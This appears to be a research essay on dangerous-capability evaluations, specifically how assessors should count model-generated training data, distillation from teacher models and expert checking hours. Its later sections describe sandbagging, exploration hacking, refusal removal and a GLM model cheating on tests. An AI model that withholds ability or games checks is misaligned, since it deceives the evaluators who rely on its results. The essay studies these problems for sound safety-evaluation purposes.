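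*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of AI companies' practices from the website AI Lab Watch, recommends that developers fine-tune their models before testing them for dangerous capabilities. It suggests training in general skills such as using tools, and perhaps in the dangerous field itself. It also recommends publishing enough detail for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests were. OpenAI came closer to that level of detail with gpt-oss than Anthropic had with Claude 3, because it named the sources of its data, though not the amounts.

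Researchers have since used generated data to study dangerous skills outside company assessments. For example, Kaunismaa and colleagues did so in a 2026 experiment on what adversaries might do with other companies' models. The experiment was not a developer's test of its own model before release.

### What the rules require

The Preparedness Framework defines High by what novices could do with a model's help, and does not specify who trained the model or wrote the data. OpenAI has said that tests of open models should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including fine-tuning. OpenAI still has to judge whether such a party could feasibly obtain a few thousand protocols with planted errors.

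The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 prescribes no method of elicitation and does not address who supplies training data. It requires regular risk reports with evidence of what the models can do, in which Anthropic may, but need not, state its assumptions about data. Earlier versions were more specific. The first set aside 1 per cent of computing for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced such figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from adversaries, because fixed methods can become outdated.

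Anthropic's current policy describes the adversaries for known chemical and biological weapons as individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a programme could write many expert demonstrations itself, while adversaries with only a basic background would depend on public data and whatever a model can generate. Assessors who followed these descriptions would need a separate data budget for each type of adversary.

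The European code of practice requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of realistic misuse actors. Under that rule, developers should assume that an adversary who can query a stronger model has that model's outputs. However, the code does not state this explicitly, and a developer could comply while assuming that experts write every training example.

The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data for a different purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Act's recitals count synthetic data generation toward that total. The total therefore includes the developer's work generating data before release, but it measures that work in computing, which is the cheap part.

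At 10,000 tokens each, the 59,029 reasoning traces behind *s1* come to about 590 million tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to generate them all, roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the threshold. A developer could generate enough data to teach a specialised skill many times over without noticeably changing the model's legal position, and no one could tell from the total whether an expert had checked any of the data.

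Guidance for evaluators is no more specific about data. METR (2024) recommended measuring the capabilities that a plausible amount of further training could bring out. That amount depends on how cheaply someone can produce the training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before any release of open weights. It also says assessors should consider distillation, but as one of several ways to get around a model's safeguards, not as a source of training data for a dangerous skill.

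## Whether an assessment should count generated data as free

Models generated much of the training data in OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, but neither OpenAI nor the rules for such assessments specify how to count generated data against an adversary's data budget. An assessor can treat this data as free, which means leaving it out of the budget. The case for this is clearest for self-generated data, because the adversary needs no other model to produce it.

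### The argument for the target model's own outputs

The argument has three premises:

1. An assessment should set an upper bound on what the relevant adversary could do with the target model.
2. Anyone who holds the model's weights can have it write as much text as they like.
3. An assessment should not charge the adversary for something that every such adversary already has.

If all three are true, the target model's outputs are free data.

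The premise about upper bounds comes from Redwood Research, which requires the assessment team to be at least as capable as the people it represents. A team that refuses to use data its adversary could produce overnight doesn't meet that condition. Redwood Research does not discuss data budgets, so the rest of the argument goes beyond its published position. Redwood Research does list the expense of human demonstrations as one reason supervised fine-tuning might fail to bring out a skill, and free self-generated data would weaken that reason.

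Wallace and colleagues followed the argument in practice. They limited their imagined adversary's computing budget but stated no limit on how many solutions gpt-oss could write for its own training.

### Comparing models and tracing a skill

Some assessments compare models instead of estimating what an adversary could do, and treating generated data as free can distort the comparison. Suppose one model solves 20 per cent of a set of tasks and another solves 2 per cent. With one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks and an automatic checker, the better model collects 200 demonstrations for its own training and the weaker one collects 20, so training will probably widen the gap between them. A risk assessment should include the wider gap, because an adversary choosing between the two would benefit from it. But a developer who wants to know which model had more of the skill before training should train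 both on the same data. Wallace and colleagues did this when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to see whether filtering out biological material had made a difference. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same mixture of data they had used for gpt-oss.

OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to the harm people could already do with existing models. It gave this marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. A fair comparison would require training the rival models on their own outputs too. Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at marginal risk, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through increases that each look small. An upper bound on a model's absolute capabilities guards against this, and the argument for counting generated data as free applies to that kind of bound.

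Other researchers want to trace a skill to its source, for example to find out whether removing certain documents from pretraining would have prevented it. The price of the training data is irrelevant to them. They need to know how much information came from outside the model, which measures such as excess description length are meant to estimate. Li and Liu similarly ask researchers to name the mechanism behind a capability gain, not just report its size.

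### What the adversary can run

The premise that anyone can sample from the model is true only of people who have the weights. An adversary with fine-tuning access can generate data too, but every output and training file passes through the provider's servers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, automatic filters and account bans all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Fifty thousand attempts at a weapons-related task could draw the provider's attention, although a few hundred might not. For this adversary, the outputs cost little money but carry a risk of discovery, so an assessor could count them as free up to the number that would probably go unnoticed.

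Someone who can only chat with the model cannot train it. They could use its answers to train a different model, but that second model would then be the target and the first would be its teacher.

Even with the weights, an adversary needs suitable hardware. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, as too large to run locally in practice. An adversary would have to rent data-centre chips or wait for a smaller model, which may not take long. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

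Lacking engineering skill may not stop a novice, because he can use a model that a more capable group has retrained and published. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. An assessor can reasonably assume that a novice won't retrain a model himself, but shouldn't rule out that he will get one that someone else has retrained.

### A random text generator

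Assessors can go wrong if they treat outputs as free and stop there. Imagine a program that types 100 random characters, each drawn from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, and a perfect checker that recognises any correct solution to a programming task. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible outputs, so even if 10²⁴ of them were correct, the acceptance rate would be only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴.

Some of the random generator's possible outputs are excellent programs, but no computer will ever find one. By the argument above, these outputs are still free, because anyone who has the generator can sample from it. An assessor could wrongly conclude that an adversary can get a thousand excellent demonstrations without an expert, and that the random generator is as dangerous as a model that writes them on request.

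The premises can all be true and the conclusion still be misleading, because a cheap output is different from a cheap correct output. An assessor who counts the outputs as free has to count the computing needed to find the good ones. If an adversary needs n accepted outputs, each attempt costs c dollars and his computing budget is B dollars, the lowest acceptance rate he can work with is

p = n × c / B

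At 5,000 tokens per output and $1 per million tokens, as assumed earlier, each attempt costs half a cent. To get 1,000 accepted outputs, an adversary with $100 needs an acceptance rate of 5 per cent. The required rate falls to 0.05 per cent with $10,000 and to 0.0005 per cent, or five in a million, with $1 million. A lower starting rate may be enough if the adversary retrains the model after the first few successes and the rate rises, but this cannot help the random generator, which never produces an accepted output.

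Generating data can cost much more when the tasks are long. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt to break into a simulated company network. At advertised prices, a full attempt cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, 1,000 successes would cost $2.3 million with GLM-5.2 and about $60,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Outputs at these prices are not free, even for someone who owns the weights.

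The thought experiment also shows how much a perfect checker can contribute. An accepted program from the random generator would carry about 578 bits of information, all from the checker. If the checker also showed which characters were right, it would take at most 9,500 guesses to produce a correct program. An acceptance rate therefore means little unless the assessor states what the checker tests and how much feedback it gives. Li and Liu similarly treat what a model can reach in practice as depending partly on the evaluation signal.

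With real models, a checker can also accept outputs that don't show the skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the firm Irregular's tests of a newer GLM model's cybersecurity skills. A filter that checks only the answer would keep a cheating run, and a model trained on it might learn the shortcut. For some tasks a shortcut is all an adversary wants, but it may not work outside the test. Assessors should read a sample of the accepted outputs before using the acceptance rate to estimate an adversary's costs.

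### Elicited, taught and free

One objection to counting self-generated data as free is that assessors could no longer distinguish elicited capabilities from taught ones. If they allow a model unlimited training data that it generated itself, almost anything it learns will look like a capability it already had.

The objection confuses the price of a skill with its source. A skill can be cheap or expensive to obtain whether training elicits it or teaches it:

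| | Cheap to obtain | Expensive to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited | Programming in a password-locked model, which one demonstration can unlock | A laboratory protocol that the model gets right in 2 per cent of attempts, when only an expert can tell which |
| Taught | Chess, from 20 billion tokens of positions and moves chosen by Stockfish | A laboratory technique that only a few specialists know and nobody has written down |

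The data budget should include the price of generated data, because it matters to an adversary. A developer deciding what to remove from the next model's training data also needs to know where the skill came from. An assessor can record both the price and the source by stating the acceptance rate before training, which is the share of attempts that were accepted. A skill that appeared in 2 per cent of attempts was clearly present before training, however many accepted outputs went into the training set.

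A sudden improvement in test scores is poor evidence of the source. In Li and Liu's framework for reinforcement learning, a rare answer overtakes a common one when

(reward of the rare answer − reward of the common answer) / β > ln(old probability of the common answer / old probability of the rare one)

The warehouse model starts at six in one program out of a thousand, so the right-hand side is about 6.9. With rewards of 1 and 0, correct programs outnumber incorrect ones when β is below 0.145. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of correct programs from 13 to 96 per cent, even though the model could already write them.

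The objection is stronger when self-generated data come from a long search with a check at every step, a process Li and Liu would count as creating a capability. The data are still free to anyone who has the weights, the checker and the computing power. The assessor should report the search, because saying only that the model trained on its own outputs would suggest that it needed no outside help.

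### A model that withholds its ability

Another objection is that a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If such a model writes its own training data, it can write bad data, and an assessor who trains it on that data will underestimate what it can do.

The harm this does depends on the checker. Suppose a model could write good outputs half the time but lowers the rate to 2 per cent during the assessment. With an automatic checker to filter out the bad outputs, the cost of generating 1,000 accepted ones rises from $10 to $250, which is still a small expense for the assessor. To hide the skill from an assessor with a $1 million computing budget, the model would have to succeed fewer than about five times in a million attempts.

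The same behaviour is much more effective if only experts can check the outputs. At 2 per cent, the assessor finds that checking takes longer than writing the demonstrations by hand, and reports that 2,000 expert hours are needed. An adversary who gets the model's full performance would need only 433, so the assessment would overstate the obstacle by a factor of almost five.

Withholding can also defeat reinforcement learning. Redwood Research describes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids promising strategies so that training never finds and rewards them. It suggests that people could propose a strategy and check that the model follows it, or write substitute solutions when performance looks suspiciously poor. Both remedies take human labour, which the assessor has to count.

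Human demonstrations don't fully solve the problem either. Redwood Research explains that a model may recognise which text it wrote itself. It could then imitate human demonstrations faithfully during training but underperform again when it has to continue its own text in the test. One proposed remedy is to replace parts of the model's outputs with human text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word.

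Because a model may withhold its abilities when generating data, there is reason to run the assessment with other data as well, such as expert demonstrations or another model's outputs, and to treat a poor result from self-generated data alone as weak evidence of safety. The assessment can still count self-generated data as free, since bad data from a withholding model cost no more than good data from a cooperative one.

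### Who has access to a stronger model

The same argument applies to a stronger model's outputs only if the adversary can obtain them, as he can from an open-weight teacher. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model, and refusals are a small obstacle because the user can remove them. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist clever prompts. An assessor can treat an open-weight teacher's outputs as free if the assessment names the teacher and includes the cost of computing.

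The provider of a closed model that the public can query can limit access by refusing requests, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. @IT reports that companies object to distillation under their terms of service rather than copyright, because the legal position is uncertain. Breaching those terms is unlikely to worry someone planning a mass attack. Refusals are a greater obstacle, but many useful requests look harmless. For example, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols, a task that need not have looked dangerous. It seems reasonable to count a few thousand ordinary-looking outputs from such a model as free, but much less reasonable to count a million answers to openly harmful questions that way.

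A few models are unavailable to almost everyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyber-attacks by itself. Its outputs would be free to Anthropic's staff and perhaps to a state that stole the model. An assessment about lone criminals should leave out such a teacher, at least until a similar model becomes public.

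### Why someone would train the weaker model

An adversary who can already use a stronger model seems to have little reason to train a weaker one. If he can ask the stronger model for help, the danger comes from that model, and the weaker one adds none.

This reply holds when the stronger model has open weights, is affordable to run and does what its user wants. Training a weaker student on its outputs would then be wasted effort for most purposes. The reply fails when the stronger model refuses the harmful task but will write harmless-looking training data. A student trained on that data no longer refuses, and it runs where no provider can monitor it, as in the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

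People already choose models for what they permit as well as for how capable they are. After a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked closed frontier models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT, the company used an open-weight GLM model for its defence instead. Attackers also have reason to choose permissive models. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic makes Claude and competes with the maker of GLM, so this comparison needs independent confirmation.

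Cost is another reason. For cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI used the developers' advertised prices to calculate a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Somebody who wants to attack thousands of targets might pay for an expensive teacher once and run a cheap student afterwards. The student also remains usable if the provider withdraws the teacher or closes the account.

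These considerations suggest that assessors should worry most about closed teachers that an adversary can query but can't freely misuse. An open-weight teacher matters mainly when the target model is much smaller or cheaper to run than the teacher.

### When a teacher becomes available to everyone

A closed teacher's advantage over open models is temporary. In 2026, several groups measured how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. AISI and CAISI ran their own evaluations. Barry applied a version of Epoch's index to cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka (2026) used a progress index from the company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

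| Source | When | Skill | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 2 months when the best open model came out, 3 months a month later |

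The figures differ partly because they were calculated differently. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI says the real gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best.

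CAISI's results fit the first reason. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test that CAISI built, the models scored 42 and 61 respectively.

The lag that Raschka reports also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the Claude model's release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. The lag at release shows how long a closed teacher kept its lead, and it ranged from 71 to 175 days for the other flagship models that Raschka lists.

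Nobody took these measurements with training data in mind, so applying them to teachers is an inference. They give a rough estimate of how long an assessment will stay current. Suppose assessors finish on 1 March, using the best open-weight teacher available, and a better closed model has been on sale since 1 January. If open models catch up in four to seven months, an equally good open teacher will appear between May and August, and the assessment will be out of date two to five months after it was completed. If the assessors use the closed model as the teacher instead, the result should last longer, because it already accounts for the quality of teacher that adversaries will be able to download by August.

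The general lag is only a first guess for any particular skill. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on graduate-level science questions, half a point more than Opus 4.8. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, it scored 21.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cybersecurity results. It also said the lag it measured could not be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. By late September, five months after Anthropic announced that model, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong cybersecurity abilities.

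The lag may lengthen, as @IT reports that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. But a teacher model doesn't have to match the frontier to be useful. RedMonk argues that ordinary users only need a model that is good enough for the job. By the same reasoning, once an open model can write good training data for a particular skill, it no longer matters how far ahead the closed models are.

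Redwood Research suggests both repeating evaluations and forecasting how methods will improve. Forecasts matter most to developers who publish their models' weights, because before publishing they have to account for teacher models that do not yet exist. Today's best closed model is a reasonable stand-in for the open models of the next six months.

### Three ways to count

This section compares three hypothetical accounting rules, not published positions. An assessor could charge every training example as if an expert had written it, or charge only the examples experts actually wrote. A third option is to charge all the hours experts have to spend, including checking, and list the computing and the teacher model separately.

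The earlier cost example shows how much the choice matters. It assumed 1,000 demonstrations, two hours to write each one, ten minutes to check an output, and 50 seed demonstrations when a model does the writing.

| How the demonstrations are made | Charge every example (without seeds) | Charge only expert-written examples | Charge expert hours | Computing, stated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
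| Experts write all of them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Model writes, program checks, 2% pass | 1,000 | 50 | 100 plus building the checker | $250 |
| Model writes, experts check, 2% pass | 1,000 | 50 | 8,433 | $250 |
| Model writes, experts check, 10% pass | 1,000 | 50 | 1,767 | $50 |
| Model writes, experts check, 50% pass | 1,000 | 50 | 433 | $10 |

Suppose an adversary can get 500 hours of expert help. If the assessor counts every example as two hours of expert work, 500 hours covers only 250 examples, and all five routes appear to be out of reach. She would then miss the route that uses an automatic checker, which takes 100 hours plus the time to build the checker. If she counts only expert-written examples, he needs only 50 seed examples, and every route that uses a model appears to be within reach. But the count is 50 whether a program checks the outputs or experts spend 8,333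 hours checking them. Counting the expert hours each route takes separates the cases correctly. The adversary has enough hours for an automatic checker that is quick to build, or for a model that gets half its outputs right, but not for the other three routes.

An adversary would not spend 8,433 hours when experts could write everything in 2,000. An assessment should therefore report the hours for whichever workable route takes the fewest, which for expert checking at 2 per cent is 2,000. In that case the model's ability to generate data saves the adversary nothing, however little the outputs cost.

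Hours have drawbacks as a unit. A programmer with common skills is easier to find than someone who knows a rare technique, so the assessor should say what qualifications the work requires. Experts also work at different speeds, and those who help with a lawful assessment may be quicker or slower than those an adversary could recruit. Counting examples instead of hours only hides these differences, because the time needed to produce each example varies in the same way.

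### Drafts, textbooks and later teachers

Experts often edit a model's draft instead of rejecting it or writing from scratch. Suppose the microbiologist spends ten minutes reading a pea protocol and another 20 adding the missing pipette tips and correcting the dilutions. A thousand edited protocols take her 500 hours, plus 100 for the seeds. An assessor who counts every example would report 1,000 examples. One who counts only expert-written examples would report either 50 or 1,050, depending on whether an edited draft counts as expert-written. An assessor who counts hours would report 600 without having to decide who wrote the edited drafts.

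In the same example, an expert could also save time by editing outputs instead of filtering them. If reading takes c minutes, repairs take r minutes and the acceptance rate is p, editing takes c + r minutes per demonstration and filtering takes c/p. At ten minutes and 2 per cent, filtering takes 500 minutes, so editing is faster if the average repair takes less than 490 minutes. It is faster than writing from scratch if the repair takes less than 110. An assessment that assumes outputs are either accepted or rejected whole may therefore overestimate how much expert time an adversary needs.

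When a model generates training data by rewriting textbooks, the assessment should count only the expert hours an adversary still has to obtain. Experts spent thousands of hours writing the library that Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn into 455 million tokens of training data. An adversary could buy or borrow those books, so the assessment should include the price of any he buys but not the hours spent writing them. Charging for every generated example would also overstate the data's cost. If he needs a specialist to tell him which books to use, her time counts, as does the work of obtaining an unpublished manual. The assessment would list GPT-4 as the teacher.

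The last case is a teacher that comes out after the assessment. Suppose experts have to check the outputs and the best teacher available gets 2 per cent of them right, so the assessors report 2,000 hours of writing by hand. Six months later a new open-weight model gets 50 per cent right, and the need falls to 433 hours. An assessor who had charged every example would still report 1,000, and one who had charged only the expert-written examples would still report 50 for any route with a model, so neither figure would show that anything had changed. The count of hours also goes out of date, but if the assessment states the acceptance rate, anyone can recalculate it:

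expert hours = 100 + 167/p

The 100 hours are for the seeds, and the 167 are for checking 1,000 outputs at ten minutes each. An adversary with 500 hours has enough time to filter once p reaches about 42 per cent. Assessors could publish that number, along with any similar limit for editing drafts, as the point at which their result no longer holds. To test a new teacher against it, an expert would need to read perhaps a hundred of its outputs, which takes about 17 hours. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to estimate before the release how soon a teacher will pass the limit.
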